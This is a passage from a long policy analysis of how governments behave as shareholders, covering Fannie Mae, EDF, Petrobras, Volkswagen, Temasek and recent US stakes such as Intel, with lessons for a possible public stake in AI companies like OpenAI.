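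President Trump has used Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to make borrowing cheaper. In January 2026 he told them to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds, which he presented as a way to bring down housing costs before the November elections (Bloomberg, *Trump Tells Fannie, Freddie to Buy $200 Billion of Mortgage Debt*, 2026). He said the companies had the cash because he hadn't sold them in his first term. Slodysko (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, then quietly allowed them to buy nearly twice as much, which could expose them to a new level of risk.

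Pulte also chairs Fannie Mae's board, whose members owe their legal duties only to the FHFA, not to the company or its shareholders. Fannie Mae warns investors that the agency may require actions that reduce its profit, according to the risk factors reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. The bond purchases haven't reduced profit yet. Fannie Mae earned $297 million more from its investments in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because it held more bonds. But the extra bonds increase the capital it needs, which makes the company harder to release from conservatorship.

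Trump has also promoted the companies' value, suggesting in June 2026 that they were worth $1 trillion together. Fannie Mae's shares jumped by as much as 10.4% before falling back. Analysts at the investment bank KBW estimated $200 billion to $250 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026). If KBW is right, the Treasury's liquidation preference already exceeds their combined value.

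The government is not close to selling its stakes in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he imagined dealing with the ownership structure "the next year, the year after" (Mueller (2026), in *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). A KBW analyst thinks the chance of a sale in 2027 is also shrinking as attention turns to the 2028 election (Finkelstein (2026), in *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years*).

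### What other shareholders could do about it

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue a private controlling shareholder that uses the company for its own purposes at their expense. Suing the federal government is much harder because it is immune unless Congress has agreed to that kind of lawsuit. Congress has agreed mainly to claims over broken contracts and property taken without compensation.

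The law professors Kahan and Rock (2011), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, examined whether public law makes up for the missing protection. They found little hope of controlling political interference, either through courts afterward or through legal structures set up in advance, such as the dedicated trust that held AIG's shares and the separate management company that held RBS's. They thought the government should either invent better forms of accountability or sell quickly.

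Courts have mostly sided with the government in shareholders' lawsuits over the rescues of AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2015 a judge found that the Fed had no legal authority to demand AIG's shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. An appeals court later threw out their claim. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had acted within its powers when it agreed to sweep Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's profits to the Treasury. In 2023, however, a jury awarded the two companies' shareholders $612 million for a breach of their implied contract with the companies, about 0.2% of the dividends the Treasury has received.

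It isn't always clear when a government controls a company. Kahan and Rock list Citigroup among the companies that the United States controlled after the crisis, but Davidoff (2011) calls the same stake, about a third of the bank, noncontrolling. A government that owned half of OpenAI and had seats on its board would probably control it, while one that owned 5% would not. Microsoft might therefore have less protection against a government that owned half of OpenAI than against a private investor with the same stake.

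### Profit, politics or repayment

| Company | State's largest claim | Money in | Money back | Exit | Main pressure from the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 61% | $49.5 billion | $39 billion | December 2013 | Repayment and a quick sale |
| AIG | 92% | $182.3 billion | $205 billion | December 2012 | Financial stability, then repayment |
| RBS | 84.4% | £45.5 billion | £35 billion | May 2025 | Repayment, with political demands over lending and pay |
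| Fannie Mae | Preferred stock and a warrant for 79.9% | $119.8 billion | About $181 billion | None | Profit for the Treasury, then cheaper mortgages |
| Freddie Mac | Preferred stock and a warrant for 79.9% | $71.6 billion | $119.7 billion | None | Profit for the Treasury, then cheaper mortgages |

The sums are not adjusted for inflation or for the interest the governments paid to borrow the money, so the losses were larger and the gains smaller than they look.

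At GM, AIG and RBS, officials wanted the companies to be profitable mainly so that they could sell the government's shares and recover its money. They therefore behaved somewhat like private investors, approving painful cuts and, in AIG's case, accepting the sale of large businesses. Politicians with other aims, such as keeping dealerships open, increasing business lending or reducing bonuses, won on particular points but never took over the companies' strategy.

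Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no such end point after 2012, because no amount of dividends could pay off the Treasury's claim. The government took their profits for as long as it was convenient and later found the companies useful for lowering mortgage rates. It pushed for profit at some times and against caution at others, depending on what the administration needed.

A government stake in an AI company would probably start out more like the one in Fannie Mae than the one in GM. Under the Sanders bill or OpenAI's proposal, the government would put in no money, so it would have nothing to recover and no obvious date to sell. If the fund paid a yearly dividend, each payment would be a reason to keep the shares. But the government's power over Fannie Mae comes from the conservatorship, which lets one official regulate the company and chair its board. A 5% shareholder in OpenAI would have no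 comparable power. The commission in the Sanders bill would hold half the votes but would not write the rules.

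## Long-held stakes in Equinor, EDF, Petrobras, Volkswagen and Temasek's companies

A government with no plan to sell its AI shares might behave more like the states that have owned parts of large companies for decades than like the governments that rescued GM and RBS. Norway, France, Brazil, Singapore and the German state of Lower Saxony are all long-term owners, and they have treated their companies in very different ways. Five cases this varied can't show what a typical state owner does, but they give some idea of when an owner protects a company's profit and when it spends it.

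### Norway's oil company and Norway's oil fund

The Norwegian state's stake in Equinor is separate from its oil fund, though writers on public ownership often confuse the two. Equinor, formerly Statoil, is an oil company that sold some of its shares to private investors in 2001. The state now holds 67% of the shares and the same percentage of the votes, because the company has only one class of share, according to Equinor's *Our shareholders*. The oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, holds savings worth more than $2 trillion and invests only outside Norway, so it owns no part of Equinor. A much smaller state pension fund, which Folketrygdfondet manages, invests at home and owns about 3.2% of Equinor.

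Norway's oil fund and its stake in Equinor are easy to mix up because Equinor's dividends go into the fund, along with the state's other oil income. But they give the state different interests. If Norway stopped looking for oil tomorrow, Equinor's shares would probably fall at once. The fund would receive less new money in later years, but its existing savings would hardly lose value because they are spread over thousands of companies around the world. Those savings might even make it easier to give up oil, since they provide the country with another income. People's Policy Project draws the same distinction and likens the Sanders plan to the Equinor stake.

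The Norwegian state sorts the 69 companies its ministries own directly into two groups by its goal as owner, according to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *What the State owns*. Some, such as the national opera, exist to serve public goals. The state wants the others, including Equinor, to deliver "the highest possible return over time in a sustainable manner". Its holdings in this second group were worth 1,073 billion kroner at the end of 2025.

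The Norwegian government says it began to manage its companies more professionally in the late 1990s after "some costly lessons learnt". Since 2002 its policy has been to run competitive companies for profit and to keep its role as owner apart from its other roles. According to the principles in Equinor's *The Norwegian state as shareholder*, the state makes its decisions as an owner at the annual meeting and leaves the board responsible for meeting its targets. The separation was incomplete at Equinor for about 20 years because the petroleum ministry both held the shares and handled cases and complaints about the oil industry. The government moved the shares to the trade ministry after a member of parliament complained of an "unfortunate mixture of roles", according to EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership*.

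Ministers have mostly kept to the policy, even when Equinor has embarrassed them. In 2009 environmental groups asked shareholders at the annual meeting to take the company out of Canada's oil sands, a particularly dirty source of oil. One of the governing parties agreed, but the state treated this as a business decision and didn't support the proposal. Equinor sold the project in 2016, at a loss of roughly half a billion dollars, because it wasn't making money.

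Equinor planned to increase renewables and low-carbon projects from 4% of its investment in 2020 to 50% in 2030, and the Norwegian government included this goal in its account of the company. In February 2025 Equinor dropped the target, as several private oil companies had done with theirs, and the state didn't make it reverse the decision.

Leaving the company alone didn't always bring good returns either. Equinor lost more than $20 billion in the United States between 2007 and 2019. ACCR, an Australian group that campaigns on climate through shareholder votes, notes in *Shareholder resolution to Equinor on assessment of consistency of company strategy* that the company's production abroad has grown tenfold since 2001. ACCR argues that this growth conflicts with the state's climate expectations and has earned too little. If so, tougher questions from the state might have reduced Equinor's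 oil production and increased the state's returns.

### Do the shares hold back Norwegian climate policy?

Like Sanders and Schneier, Prospect uses Norway as a warning. It presents the country as reluctant to act against an industry that funds it, since Norway still issues oil and gas licenses in the Arctic and has promised to develop the industry rather than dismantle it. Norway does depend on oil money, but very little of this dependence comes from owning shares.

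Norway taxes profits from oil and gas production at 78%. When Equinor makes an extra dollar of this profit in Norway, the state collects 78 cents in tax. It also owns 67% of the company, so its share of the remaining 22 cents is about 15 cents, which brings its total to 93 cents. If the state sold all its shares, it would still collect the 78 cents in tax.

The state also owns parts of many oil and gas fields directly. It pays its share of the costs and receives its share of the income, and a separate state company, Petoro, manages these holdings. At Troll, the country's largest gas field, the state directly owns 56% and Equinor owns about 31%. The state's income from each extra dollar of profit at Troll is roughly as follows.

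| Source of income | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| The state's own part of the field | 56 |
| Tax on the other owners' profit | 34 |
| The state's shares in Equinor | 4.5 |
| Total | about 95 |

The Norwegian government would have nearly as much reason to protect its oil income without its Equinor shares, because it earns much more from petroleum taxes and its direct stakes in oil and gas fields. The industry also employs many voters. So nobody can infer the effect of the shares from Norway's climate policy.

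The record of other North Sea countries suggests that owning shares doesn't determine whether a government supports new drilling. Britain had sold its stake in BP by the 1990s, yet its ministers were still promoting new oil and gas licenses in 2023. The Danish state owned 20% of the country's main fields when parliament ended new licensing rounds in 2020. Danish oil income was small by then, which probably made the decision easier.

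When the Norwegian parliament wanted cleaner production, it used its power to approve new fields. In 2014 it required Statoil and its partners to power a group of North Sea platforms with electricity from land, though the companies had objected to the cost. The requirement also applied to the private partners, whereas a vote at Statoil's annual meeting would have bound only Statoil.

American AI companies pay little tax, so a stake in OpenAI would be most of the government's financial interest in the company rather than a small addition to tax revenue. We can therefore learn something from Norway about how a country behaves when it depends on one industry, but almost nothing about what a stake would add in the United States.

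### EDF sells cheap power to its rivals

France owned 84% of EDF, which runs the country's nuclear power stations, when electricity prices soared at the end of 2021. A presidential election was due in April 2022, and the government had promised that regulated electricity prices would rise by no more than 4% that year. It also wanted EDF to be financially healthy enough to build new reactors, but keeping bills low was more urgent.

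EDF already had to sell 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year to competing suppliers at a low fixed price. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the government raised the quota to 120 so that the competitors could keep their own prices down. The market price was about ten times the fixed price when S&P Global (2022) covered the dispute.

EDF had to buy the extra power at €257.95 per megawatt-hour and resell it at €46.20, according to its *Update on the claims relating to the allocation of additional 20TWh*. It lost €211.75 on each megawatt-hour, or about €4.2 billion on the full 20 million megawatt-hours. EDF put the total damage at €8.34 billion, because the measure also lowered the prices it could charge its own customers.

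In August 2022 the company took its owner to court, asking the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, to cancel the orders. In October it asked a lower court for compensation. The Conseil d'Etat rejected the first claim in February 2023, while the second was still pending (EDF's *Decision of the Conseil d'Etat on the appeal concerning the cancellation*). Bloomberg's *EDF Seeks $8.5 Billion From France Over Sale of Low-Priced Power* (2022) described the case as a sign of the tension between a listed company and an arm of the state.

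The lawsuit makes more sense from the point of view of the private shareholders, who owned the other 16% of EDF. If EDF had won the whole €8.34 billion at that time, the state would have paid it as the defendant but owned about €7 billion of it as a shareholder. The private shareholders would have gained the remaining €1.3 billion, roughly what the low price had cost them. Shleifer and Vishny describe politicians who like to spend other people's profits, but here the state was mostly spending its own. The state also cut the tax on electricity, which cost about as much, so it was not simply hiding the cost from the budget.

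EDF lost €17.9 billion in 2022, mainly because it had to shut many reactors for checks and repairs after engineers found corrosion in several of them. World Nuclear News' *EDF sues French government over electricity sales* reports that during the year EDF estimated the cost of the missing output at €11 billion. The final figure was about €29 billion. The state's order to sell power cheaply added noticeably to EDF's loss.

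In June 2023 the French government finished buying the EDF shares it didn't own, for about €9.7 billion. It paid €12 a share, while small investors had paid €32 when EDF was listed in 2005. The reactors came back into service, and EDF made profits of €10 billion in 2023 and €11.4 billion in 2024. The argument over prices continued under full ownership, and in 2025 the government replaced EDF's chief executive, Luc Rémont, after a long dispute with industrial companies that wanted cheaper electricity.

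Edwards and Waverman found that governments that owned the old telephone monopoly let it charge competitors higher interconnection fees. France did the opposite with EDF. One difference is that nearly all voters get an electricity bill, while very few have heard of interconnection fees.

### Petrobras and the price of gasoline

Brazil's federal government has just over half the votes at Petrobras, the national oil company, but directly owns less than a third of the company's shares. The rest belong to private investors and to other state bodies such as the development bank. The government therefore controls the company but bears only part of the cost of the decisions it makes there.

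Brazil freed fuel prices in 2002, so no law required Petrobras to sell fuel at a loss. But from 2011 to 2014 it imported gasoline and diesel at world prices and sold them in Brazil for less, because the government wanted to hold down inflation. The company's business plan was to bring domestic fuel prices into line with world prices. But its board was chaired by Guido Mantega, the finance minister, who was also responsible for inflation, and the chief executive, Maria das Graças Foster, needed his permission to raise fuel prices.

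Petrobras once estimated that it was selling gasoline 15% and diesel 13% below the world price, and that each percentage point of the gap cost it about $500 million a year, according to TB Petroleum's *Brazil said to reject Petrobras gasoline price requests*. At that rate, a 14-point gap would cost $7 billion a year. In November 2013 the government allowed a small price increase but refused to set out a plan for ending the subsidy, and Petrobras shares fell 9.2% on the next trading day, according to *Petrobras Shares Fall over Fuel-Subsidies*.

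Estimates of the total cost vary because they measure different things. The oil industry's lobbying group put the subsidies at 60 billion reais or more from 2011 (Hydrocarbon Processing). *Petrobras steps up cost cuts* (2014) reports losses of about $40 billion at the refining and distribution unit over roughly the same period, which would include any losses from inefficient refineries. *Impact of fuel prices contention in Brazil and pricing mechanisms options* compares Petrobras's prices with world prices and finds that the company gave up 98 billion reais from 2011 to 2014. On that estimate, the federal government bore less than 30 billion reais before tax through its own shares, and the other shareholders bore the rest.

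Petrobras still reported a profit of 23.6 billion reais in 2013, thanks to its oil fields. It lost 21.6 billion in 2014, but it attributes the loss to 44.6 billion of write-downs on assets that were worth less than it had thought. It separately wrote off 6.2 billion in overpayments from a huge bribery scheme. Selling fuel cheaply hurt the company more gradually. It was paying for enormous new offshore fields at the time, and it borrowed the money it might have earned from higher fuel prices, until it had more debt than any other oil company.

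Brazil then wrote rules to stop this from happening again. A 2016 law barred ministers and party officials from the boards of state companies and required independent directors. Petrobras began to set its fuel prices in line with world prices, and it changed its bylaws so that the government would have to compensate it for any task that a private company wouldn't take on. In May 2018 truck drivers blocked the country's roads over the price of diesel. The government lowered the price, and although this time it paid for the reduction from the federal budget, Petrobras's chief executive still resigned.

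The rules made interference more expensive but did not end it. President Jair Bolsonaro replaced three chief executives in 2021 and 2022, largely because of fuel prices, yet Petrobras kept its fuel prices fairly close to world levels and made a record profit of 188 billion reais in 2022. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government had more success, and in May 2023 the company stopped tying its prices to the cost of imports. In March 2024 the board withheld an extra dividend, which cut the share price by about a tenth in a day, and Lula replaced the chief executive two months later. The company paid the dividend later that year, and the government, which needed the revenue, received its share.

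### Volkswagen's factories

Lower Saxony owns only 11.8% of Volkswagen but has 20% of the votes, because many of the other shares carry none. Steitz and Waldersee's *Explainer-Volkswagen Law* describes how a special law from 1960 turns this into a veto. Decisions that need three-quarters of shareholders' votes at other German companies need more than four-fifths at Volkswagen, so the other shareholders, who together have 80%, cannot pass them without the state. The company's articles of association contain the same rule and let the state appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as it keeps 15% of the ordinary shares (Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*).

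The two board seats may matter more than the veto. The supervisory board chooses and oversees the executives, and employees elect ten of its 20 members, as at other large German companies. If the employees' ten and the shareholders' ten vote against each other, the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break the tie. But when the state's two members vote with the employees, the employees' side wins by 12 to 8.

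They have good reason to join them, because most of Volkswagen's western German car plants are in Lower Saxony. If closing one raised profits by €500 million a year, the state's share would be €59 million a year, but most of the workers who lost their jobs would be its own residents and voters. The state premier, Olaf Lies, who sits on the board, said in April 2026, "For me, the focus is on securing employment in our plants at Volkswagen" (Brussels Signal's *Build Chinese cars in Volkswagen plants, says Lower Saxony's PM* (2026)).

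By then Volkswagen's sales in China had collapsed, American tariffs were expensive, and its operating profit was only 3.8% of sales in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Main points of Volkswagen's restructuring plan*. Management wanted to cut another 50,000 jobs, close four factories and move the Volkswagen brand into a separate company. The board rejected the plan in July. Lies opposed the closures, and the state feared that the new company would not be covered by the Volkswagen law, according to Murphy's *VW-Umbau* (2026).

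Management threatened to bypass the board and call a shareholders' meeting, where the employees would have no vote. Its lawyers thought a provision of German company law would allow the overhaul to pass with three-quarters of the votes. Reuters' *Explainer-Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?* predicted a long legal fight if management tried this.

On 3 September the board unanimously approved a new version of the plan, which still cuts the 50,000 jobs. Four plants have no secured work after dates between 2031 and 2034. Volkswagen's *Supervisory Board approves Future Plan 2030* leaves their future open, and the company is looking for other uses for them. *Supervisory Board approves Volkswagen rescue plan* (Di Donfrancesco 2026) reports that the company also plans to avoid compulsory redundancies until 2030. Olaf Lies later told the state parliament that splitting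 off the brand "would not have been possible with me and the state either" (Just Auto).

The state gave way on the number of jobs but insisted on its own veto and more time for the factories. Investors had expected worse, and the shares rose by 8%. The Next Web's *Volkswagen plans 50,000 more job cuts, taking the total to 100,000* (2026) notes that the 1960 law requires a two-thirds majority of the board to build or move a plant but doesn't mention closing one. The state's influence over closures came from its alliance with the employees. Government directors at OpenAI would have no such allies, because American workers don't elect half the board.

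### The state and the diesel scandal

Lower Saxony's conduct in the diesel scandal is closer to the problem Sanders and Schneier describe, because the state both owned shares in Volkswagen and was responsible for the prosecutors. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. About 10.7 million cars had the software.

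Stephan Weil, the premier at the time, sent Volkswagen his October speech to the state parliament about the scandal before he gave it. The government admitted this the next month, in Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Welche Rolle nimmt Ministerpräsident Weil in der Krisenkommunikation von oder für VW* (2015), and explained that careless statements could hurt both the company and the state in court. It refused to tell members of parliament what the company had asked it to change. Two years later an unnamed Volkswagen employee told the newspaper Bild that the company "rewrote and watered down" the speech, in the words of DW's *Lower Saxony premier says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017).

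Weil denied that the speech had been softened and pointed out that it had referred to manipulation and serious mistakes. In the same defense, *Rede des Niedersächsischen Ministerpräsidenten Stephan Weil zur Selbstauflösung des Niedersächsischen Landtages* (Weil, 2017), he said the state's holding in Volkswagen was of the greatest interest for its welfare. A government that owned no shares would have had less reason to let a company under criminal investigation read its speech first, whether or not the wording was softened.

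The prosecutors' record looks better. They asked for 13 extra staff and got all of them on time, according to Niedersächsischer Landtag's *VW-Diesel-Affäre* (2018). The justice ministry learned of the planned penalty the day before prosecutors imposed it and did not object. Weil and the state's other board member did not vote on whether Volkswagen should accept the penalty, because they had a conflict of interest. This account comes from the government, so it may be too favorable.

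In June 2018 the prosecutors ordered Volkswagen to pay €1 billion. Only €5 million of this was punishment, the legal maximum for negligent supervision. The other €995 million was their estimate of what the company had gained by cheating. Opposition politicians calculated that the payment came to about €93 a car. They also seized on a prosecutor's remark that the state couldn't let the company become too poor, though the prosecutor meant that it needed enough money left for the customers who were suing it.

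Volkswagen paid the €1 billion fine to Lower Saxony, which spent some of it on buses, bicycle routes and cleaner municipal vehicles (Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Was wurde aus der VW-Strafmilliarde* (2021)). The state owned 11.8% of the company, so it bore about €118 million of the cost and gained about €880 million on balance, leaving aside taxes and any further fall in the share price. A government with a small stake can therefore make a lot of money by fining the company.

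The fact that German regulators failed to catch the cheating for years is poor evidence against the public shareholding. The agency that approved the cars belonged to the federal government, which owned no Volkswagen shares, and German politicians had many other reasons to be lenient with the country's largest industry.

### Temasek and its companies

Singapore's finance ministry owns all of Temasek, an investment company the government set up in 1974 to hold its shares in 35 businesses. Temasek still owns about half or more of both the telephone company Singtel and Singapore Airlines, and a little over a quarter of the bank DBS. It also invests abroad, including in AI companies. Its portfolio was worth 434 billion Singapore dollars in March 2025.

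Temasek's stated aim is to earn good returns over the long term, and ministers don't take part in its investment decisions. Singapore's elected president must approve the appointment or removal of its directors and chief executive, which makes it harder for a government to appoint its friends to the board. But Temasek's separation from the government has always been more legal than social. Ho Ching ran Temasek from 2004 to 2021, and her husband was prime minister for most of that time. Teo Chee Hean, a former deputy prime minister, became its chairman in October 2025.

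In a 2006 paper, James Ang and David Ding compared Temasek's listed companies with other listed companies in Singapore during the 1990s. The Temasek companies had higher market values for their assets, even after Ang and Ding adjusted for factors such as size, debt, profitability and industry. They also had lower expenses for each dollar of sales. Most comparisons of state and private companies have found the opposite.

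Investors might pay more for a Temasek company because it is well run, or because they expect the government to look after it. Carlos Ramírez and Ling Hui Tan, who studied the same question for the International Monetary Fund, found a premium of about 20% but no sign that the companies could borrow more easily. That is some evidence against favoritism, though a government can favor companies in other ways. When Singapore moved the end of Singtel's telephone monopoly from 2007 to 2000, it paid the company 1.5 billion Singapore dollars in compensation. Temasek's companies may also have been stronger from the start, since it inherited Singtel and the national airline.

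Singapore's metro shows what can go wrong when a state owner leaves a company to pursue profit. Temasek owned 54% of SMRT, the listed company that ran most of the trains. After two major breakdowns in December 2011, a public inquiry found shortcomings in SMRT's maintenance, and many passengers blamed the company's attention to shops and dividends. State ownership did not spare SMRT from penalties. The transport regulator fined it 2 million Singapore dollars for the 2011 breakdowns and 5.4 million for another in 2015. In 2016 the government bought the trains and signals, and Temasek bought out SMRT's other shareholders, saying that the company could then concentrate on reliability without the short-term pressures of the stock market.

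Singapore's budget depends more on investment income than the Sanders bill's yearly payments would. Returns on the state's reserves, which include Temasek, pay for about a fifth of government spending. But the government may spend at most half of its expected long-term return, so a bad year for Singtel doesn't cause a shortfall in the next budget. The Sanders bill's payments would follow share prices more closely. A formula like Singapore's would give a minister less reason to worry about AI shares just before an election.

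### When states protect profit and when they spend it

| Company | State's stake | What the state wanted | Where profit and politics collided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor | 67% of shares and votes | Return | Oil sands and renewable energy | The state left the decisions to the company |
| EDF | 84% in 2022, all of it since 2023 | Low bills and new reactors | Cheap power for competitors in 2022 | EDF claimed €8.34 billion in damages |
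| Petrobras | Over half the votes, under a third of the shares | Low inflation | Fuel prices from 2011 to 2014 | About 98 billion reais in lost income |
| Volkswagen | 11.8% of shares, 20% of votes | Jobs in Lower Saxony | Factory closures in 2026 | Job cuts, but no closures yet |
| SMRT (Temasek) | 54%, all of it since 2016 | Return, then reliability | Maintenance of the metro | Breakdowns, fines and a buyout |

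The size of a government's stake doesn't explain much about whether it intervened. France spent EDF's profit even though most of it belonged to the state, while Norway, with a smaller majority, did not interfere with Equinor's. In France, Brazil and Lower Saxony, politicians stepped in when the company's decisions would have eliminated local voters' jobs or raised prices they paid every week. Norwegian politicians may have had less reason to intervene because Equinor sells most of its oil and gas abroad.

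But voter anger doesn't fully explain this, because Norwegians also had alarming electricity bills in the winter of 2021, and Statkraft, the state power company, went on selling at market prices. Norway's government instead paid most of the increase above a set price from its budget. Norway could afford this more easily than France, and it also had a nearly 20-year-old policy of running such companies for profit. Brazil's government also paid to help its truck drivers in 2018, soon after adopting similar rules, but Brazilian presidents kept replacing Petrobras's chief executives until they found one who would cooperate.

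Politicians would have fewer occasions to spend AI companies' profit. These companies employ far fewer people than Volkswagen, and few voters would notice a change in chatbot prices as quickly as a change in gasoline prices. The main temptation would probably be to influence where the companies build data centers. Otherwise, a federal shareholder would have little reason to stop them from earning as much as they could.

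Rules like Norway's would keep ministers from running OpenAI for political purposes, but would also limit what a minister worried about safety could do through the shares, just as Norwegian ministers did little about the oil sands. Norway relied on its parliament to make Statoil's platforms cleaner, and Singapore relied on a regulator to punish SMRT. An American government that held its AI shares at arm's length would need a regulator at least as willing to make decisions that cost the state money.

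## United States government stakes since 2025

Since June 2025 the federal government has acquired shares, or rights to shares, in about 40 companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favors a sovereign wealth fund for AI shares, was involved in many of the deals. Because the federal government would be the likely owner of AI shares, these stakes are more direct evidence of how that owner would behave than the public stakes in Equinor or Volkswagen, but the oldest dates back only about a year and a half.

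### About 40 companies and no official list

The government publishes no list of its holdings, so think tanks keep count. *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion at the end of July. *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) put the council's tally at 43 and the libertarian Cato Institute's at 40 by late October. Both tallies include deals still unsigned. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) leaves out investments by the Development Finance Corporation because Congress expressly gave that agency the power to own shares. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that no other agency involved in the deals has such clear authority.

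The $27.6 billion is the amount the government agreed to invest, not the value of its shares. The Intel stake cost $8.9 billion, and Ehsan calculates that it was worth about $40.6 billion at the closing price on 27 October.

Most of the companies wanted something that only the government could provide.

| Company | What the government received | What the company received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 433.3 million shares and a warrant | $8.9 billion that the government had already promised |
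| MP Materials | Preferred shares and a warrant, about 15% if converted | $400 million and a guaranteed price |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share | Approval of its sale to Nippon Steel |
| Lithium Americas | Warrants for 5% of the company and 5% of its venture with General Motors | Easier terms on a federal loan |
| GlobalFoundries | About 4%, on top of the 3% it already had | Up to $21 billion of Japanese financing for two factories |
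| Westinghouse | 20% of profits above $17.5 billion | Help with financing and permits for new reactors |
| Nine quantum computing companies | Minority stakes, not all of them settled | Letters promising $2 billion in grants |

IBM was to get half of the quantum money, according to *Stake For Dinner*, from the investment newsletter Schaeffer's. In July the Commerce Department told seven more technology companies that they would have to hand over equity to get federal funding (Nitzberg 2026, *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition*). Four others signed letters in October on similar terms, for a "minority, non-controlling, non-voting" stake. One was the fusion company Helion, in which Altman is a large investor.

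Lutnick can also threaten tariffs, halt grants and withhold export licenses. The Spokesman-Review describes him as using these powers enthusiastically to win concessions from companies. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company made a later decision because the government owned shares.

### Intel's terms

In August 2025, Intel was still waiting for much of the money Congress had set aside for it to build chip factories in the United States. That month the Commerce Department agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion at once and to go ahead with $3.2 billion for a program that makes secure chips for the military. In return, Intel issued the government shares at an average of $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that 158.7 million of the shares went into escrow, to be released as the military money arrives. If none had been released by late October,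 the shares the government held were worth about $26 billion.

The department must vote for the Intel board's nominees and proposals. It may vote as it likes only on a few matters, such as a proposal that would damage the company's relationship with the government. Roytburg adds that the department has no board seat and no right to inside information.

The government also released Intel from most of the conditions on its grants, including its rights to share in some of the profits and to take money back under an earlier payment of $2.2 billion. In *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, the law professor Tierney (2025) criticizes the government for surrendering its rights as an owner while making conditional grants unconditional. Zuckerman suspects OpenAI of seeking this kind of bargain, though the conditions the government gave up at Intel protected a subsidy, not the public's safety.

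The warrant, by contrast, discourages Intel from selling its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies and had operating losses of $10.4 billion over four quarters. If Intel gives up majority ownership of the foundry before the warrant expires in 2030, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At October's price of $93.74, those shares would be worth about $17.7 billion more than the government paid for them, mostly at the expense of the other shareholders. The government would therefore gain financially from a sale, but the warrant's deterrent effect suits a government more interested in domestic chipmaking than in profit.

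### Customers for Intel

In practice the government has been less passive than the contract suggests. Cult of Mac's *The real story behind the Apple/Intel chips deal*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, visits the Commerce Department about once a month and talks to Lutnick about customers. Intel's finance chief briefs another official every quarter. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan called Lutnick before Intel sold $20 billion of new shares in August 2026, and that Lutnick approved. The government didn't buy any of the new shares, so its percentage of the company fell. Lutnick apparently cared more about paying for Intel's factories than about maintaining that percentage.

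The best-known favor to Intel came in August 2025, when Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was in Washington to seek relief from a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. The Journal found that President Trump and Lutnick used those meetings to urge Cook to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Nvidia and SpaceX later signed deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure (MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026)). Nvidia's deal included a $5 billion investment in Intel.

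The evidence for these favors varies. Trump announced the Apple deal in June 2026 and has openly said he decided to help Intel. The account of the meetings with Cook comes from government officials who spoke to the Journal, and the Journal did not describe the request as a condition of the tariff exemption. Apple also had commercial reasons to want a second supplier, because its main one, Taiwan's TSMC, was short of capacity. Goswami (2026) reports in *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* that Trump's announcement surprised Intel's executives.

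According to Cult of Mac, Apple received its exemption before the government invested in Intel, so officials were probably pressing Apple before the government owned any shares. They wanted more chips made in the United States and fewer in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to 龙's article *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The stake may have strengthened a wish that officials already had.

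The best-documented favor the government has done for Intel is to look for customers for it, rather than to weaken rules as Sanders and Schneier expect. The equivalent in AI would be an official urging federal agencies, or companies that needed tariff relief, to use OpenAI's models. That would raise the value of a public stake in OpenAI at the expense of Anthropic and Google, even if safety rules stayed the same.

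### What the share price can't tell us

Intel's shares rose about sixfold in the year to June 2026. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, cites a Cato estimate that the company would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had only kept pace with the semiconductor industry. Lincicome attributes much of that sum to investors' belief that Intel had political support, but gives Tan's turnaround plan some of the credit. A global chip shortage also helped (Axios, *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple*, 2026), so nobody can work out the value of the government's favor from the share price alone.

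The change in Intel's share price over a single day is more informative. On the morning after Trump announced the Apple deal, Intel's shares rose by $12.72, or 10.5%, to $133.82, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*. This added about $5.5 billion to the value of the government's holding. But part of the rise would have happened whoever announced the deal, because Apple is such a large customer.

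Trump also boasted that the stake was worth $60 billion. This is some evidence that officials care about the money, an assumption that was hard to judge in the abstract. No budget document shows the gain, because federal accounts record a purchase of shares as spending and have little way to show a later rise in value. A budget official might therefore ignore the gain, but the president evidently doesn't. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House says that Trump's children manage the assets in a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading. A personal holding creates a different conflict of interest from a public one, and it could affect a decision about Intel even if the government owned no shares.

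By 27 October the shares had fallen 30% from that June morning, which took about $17 billion off the government's holding.

### MP Materials and a guaranteed price

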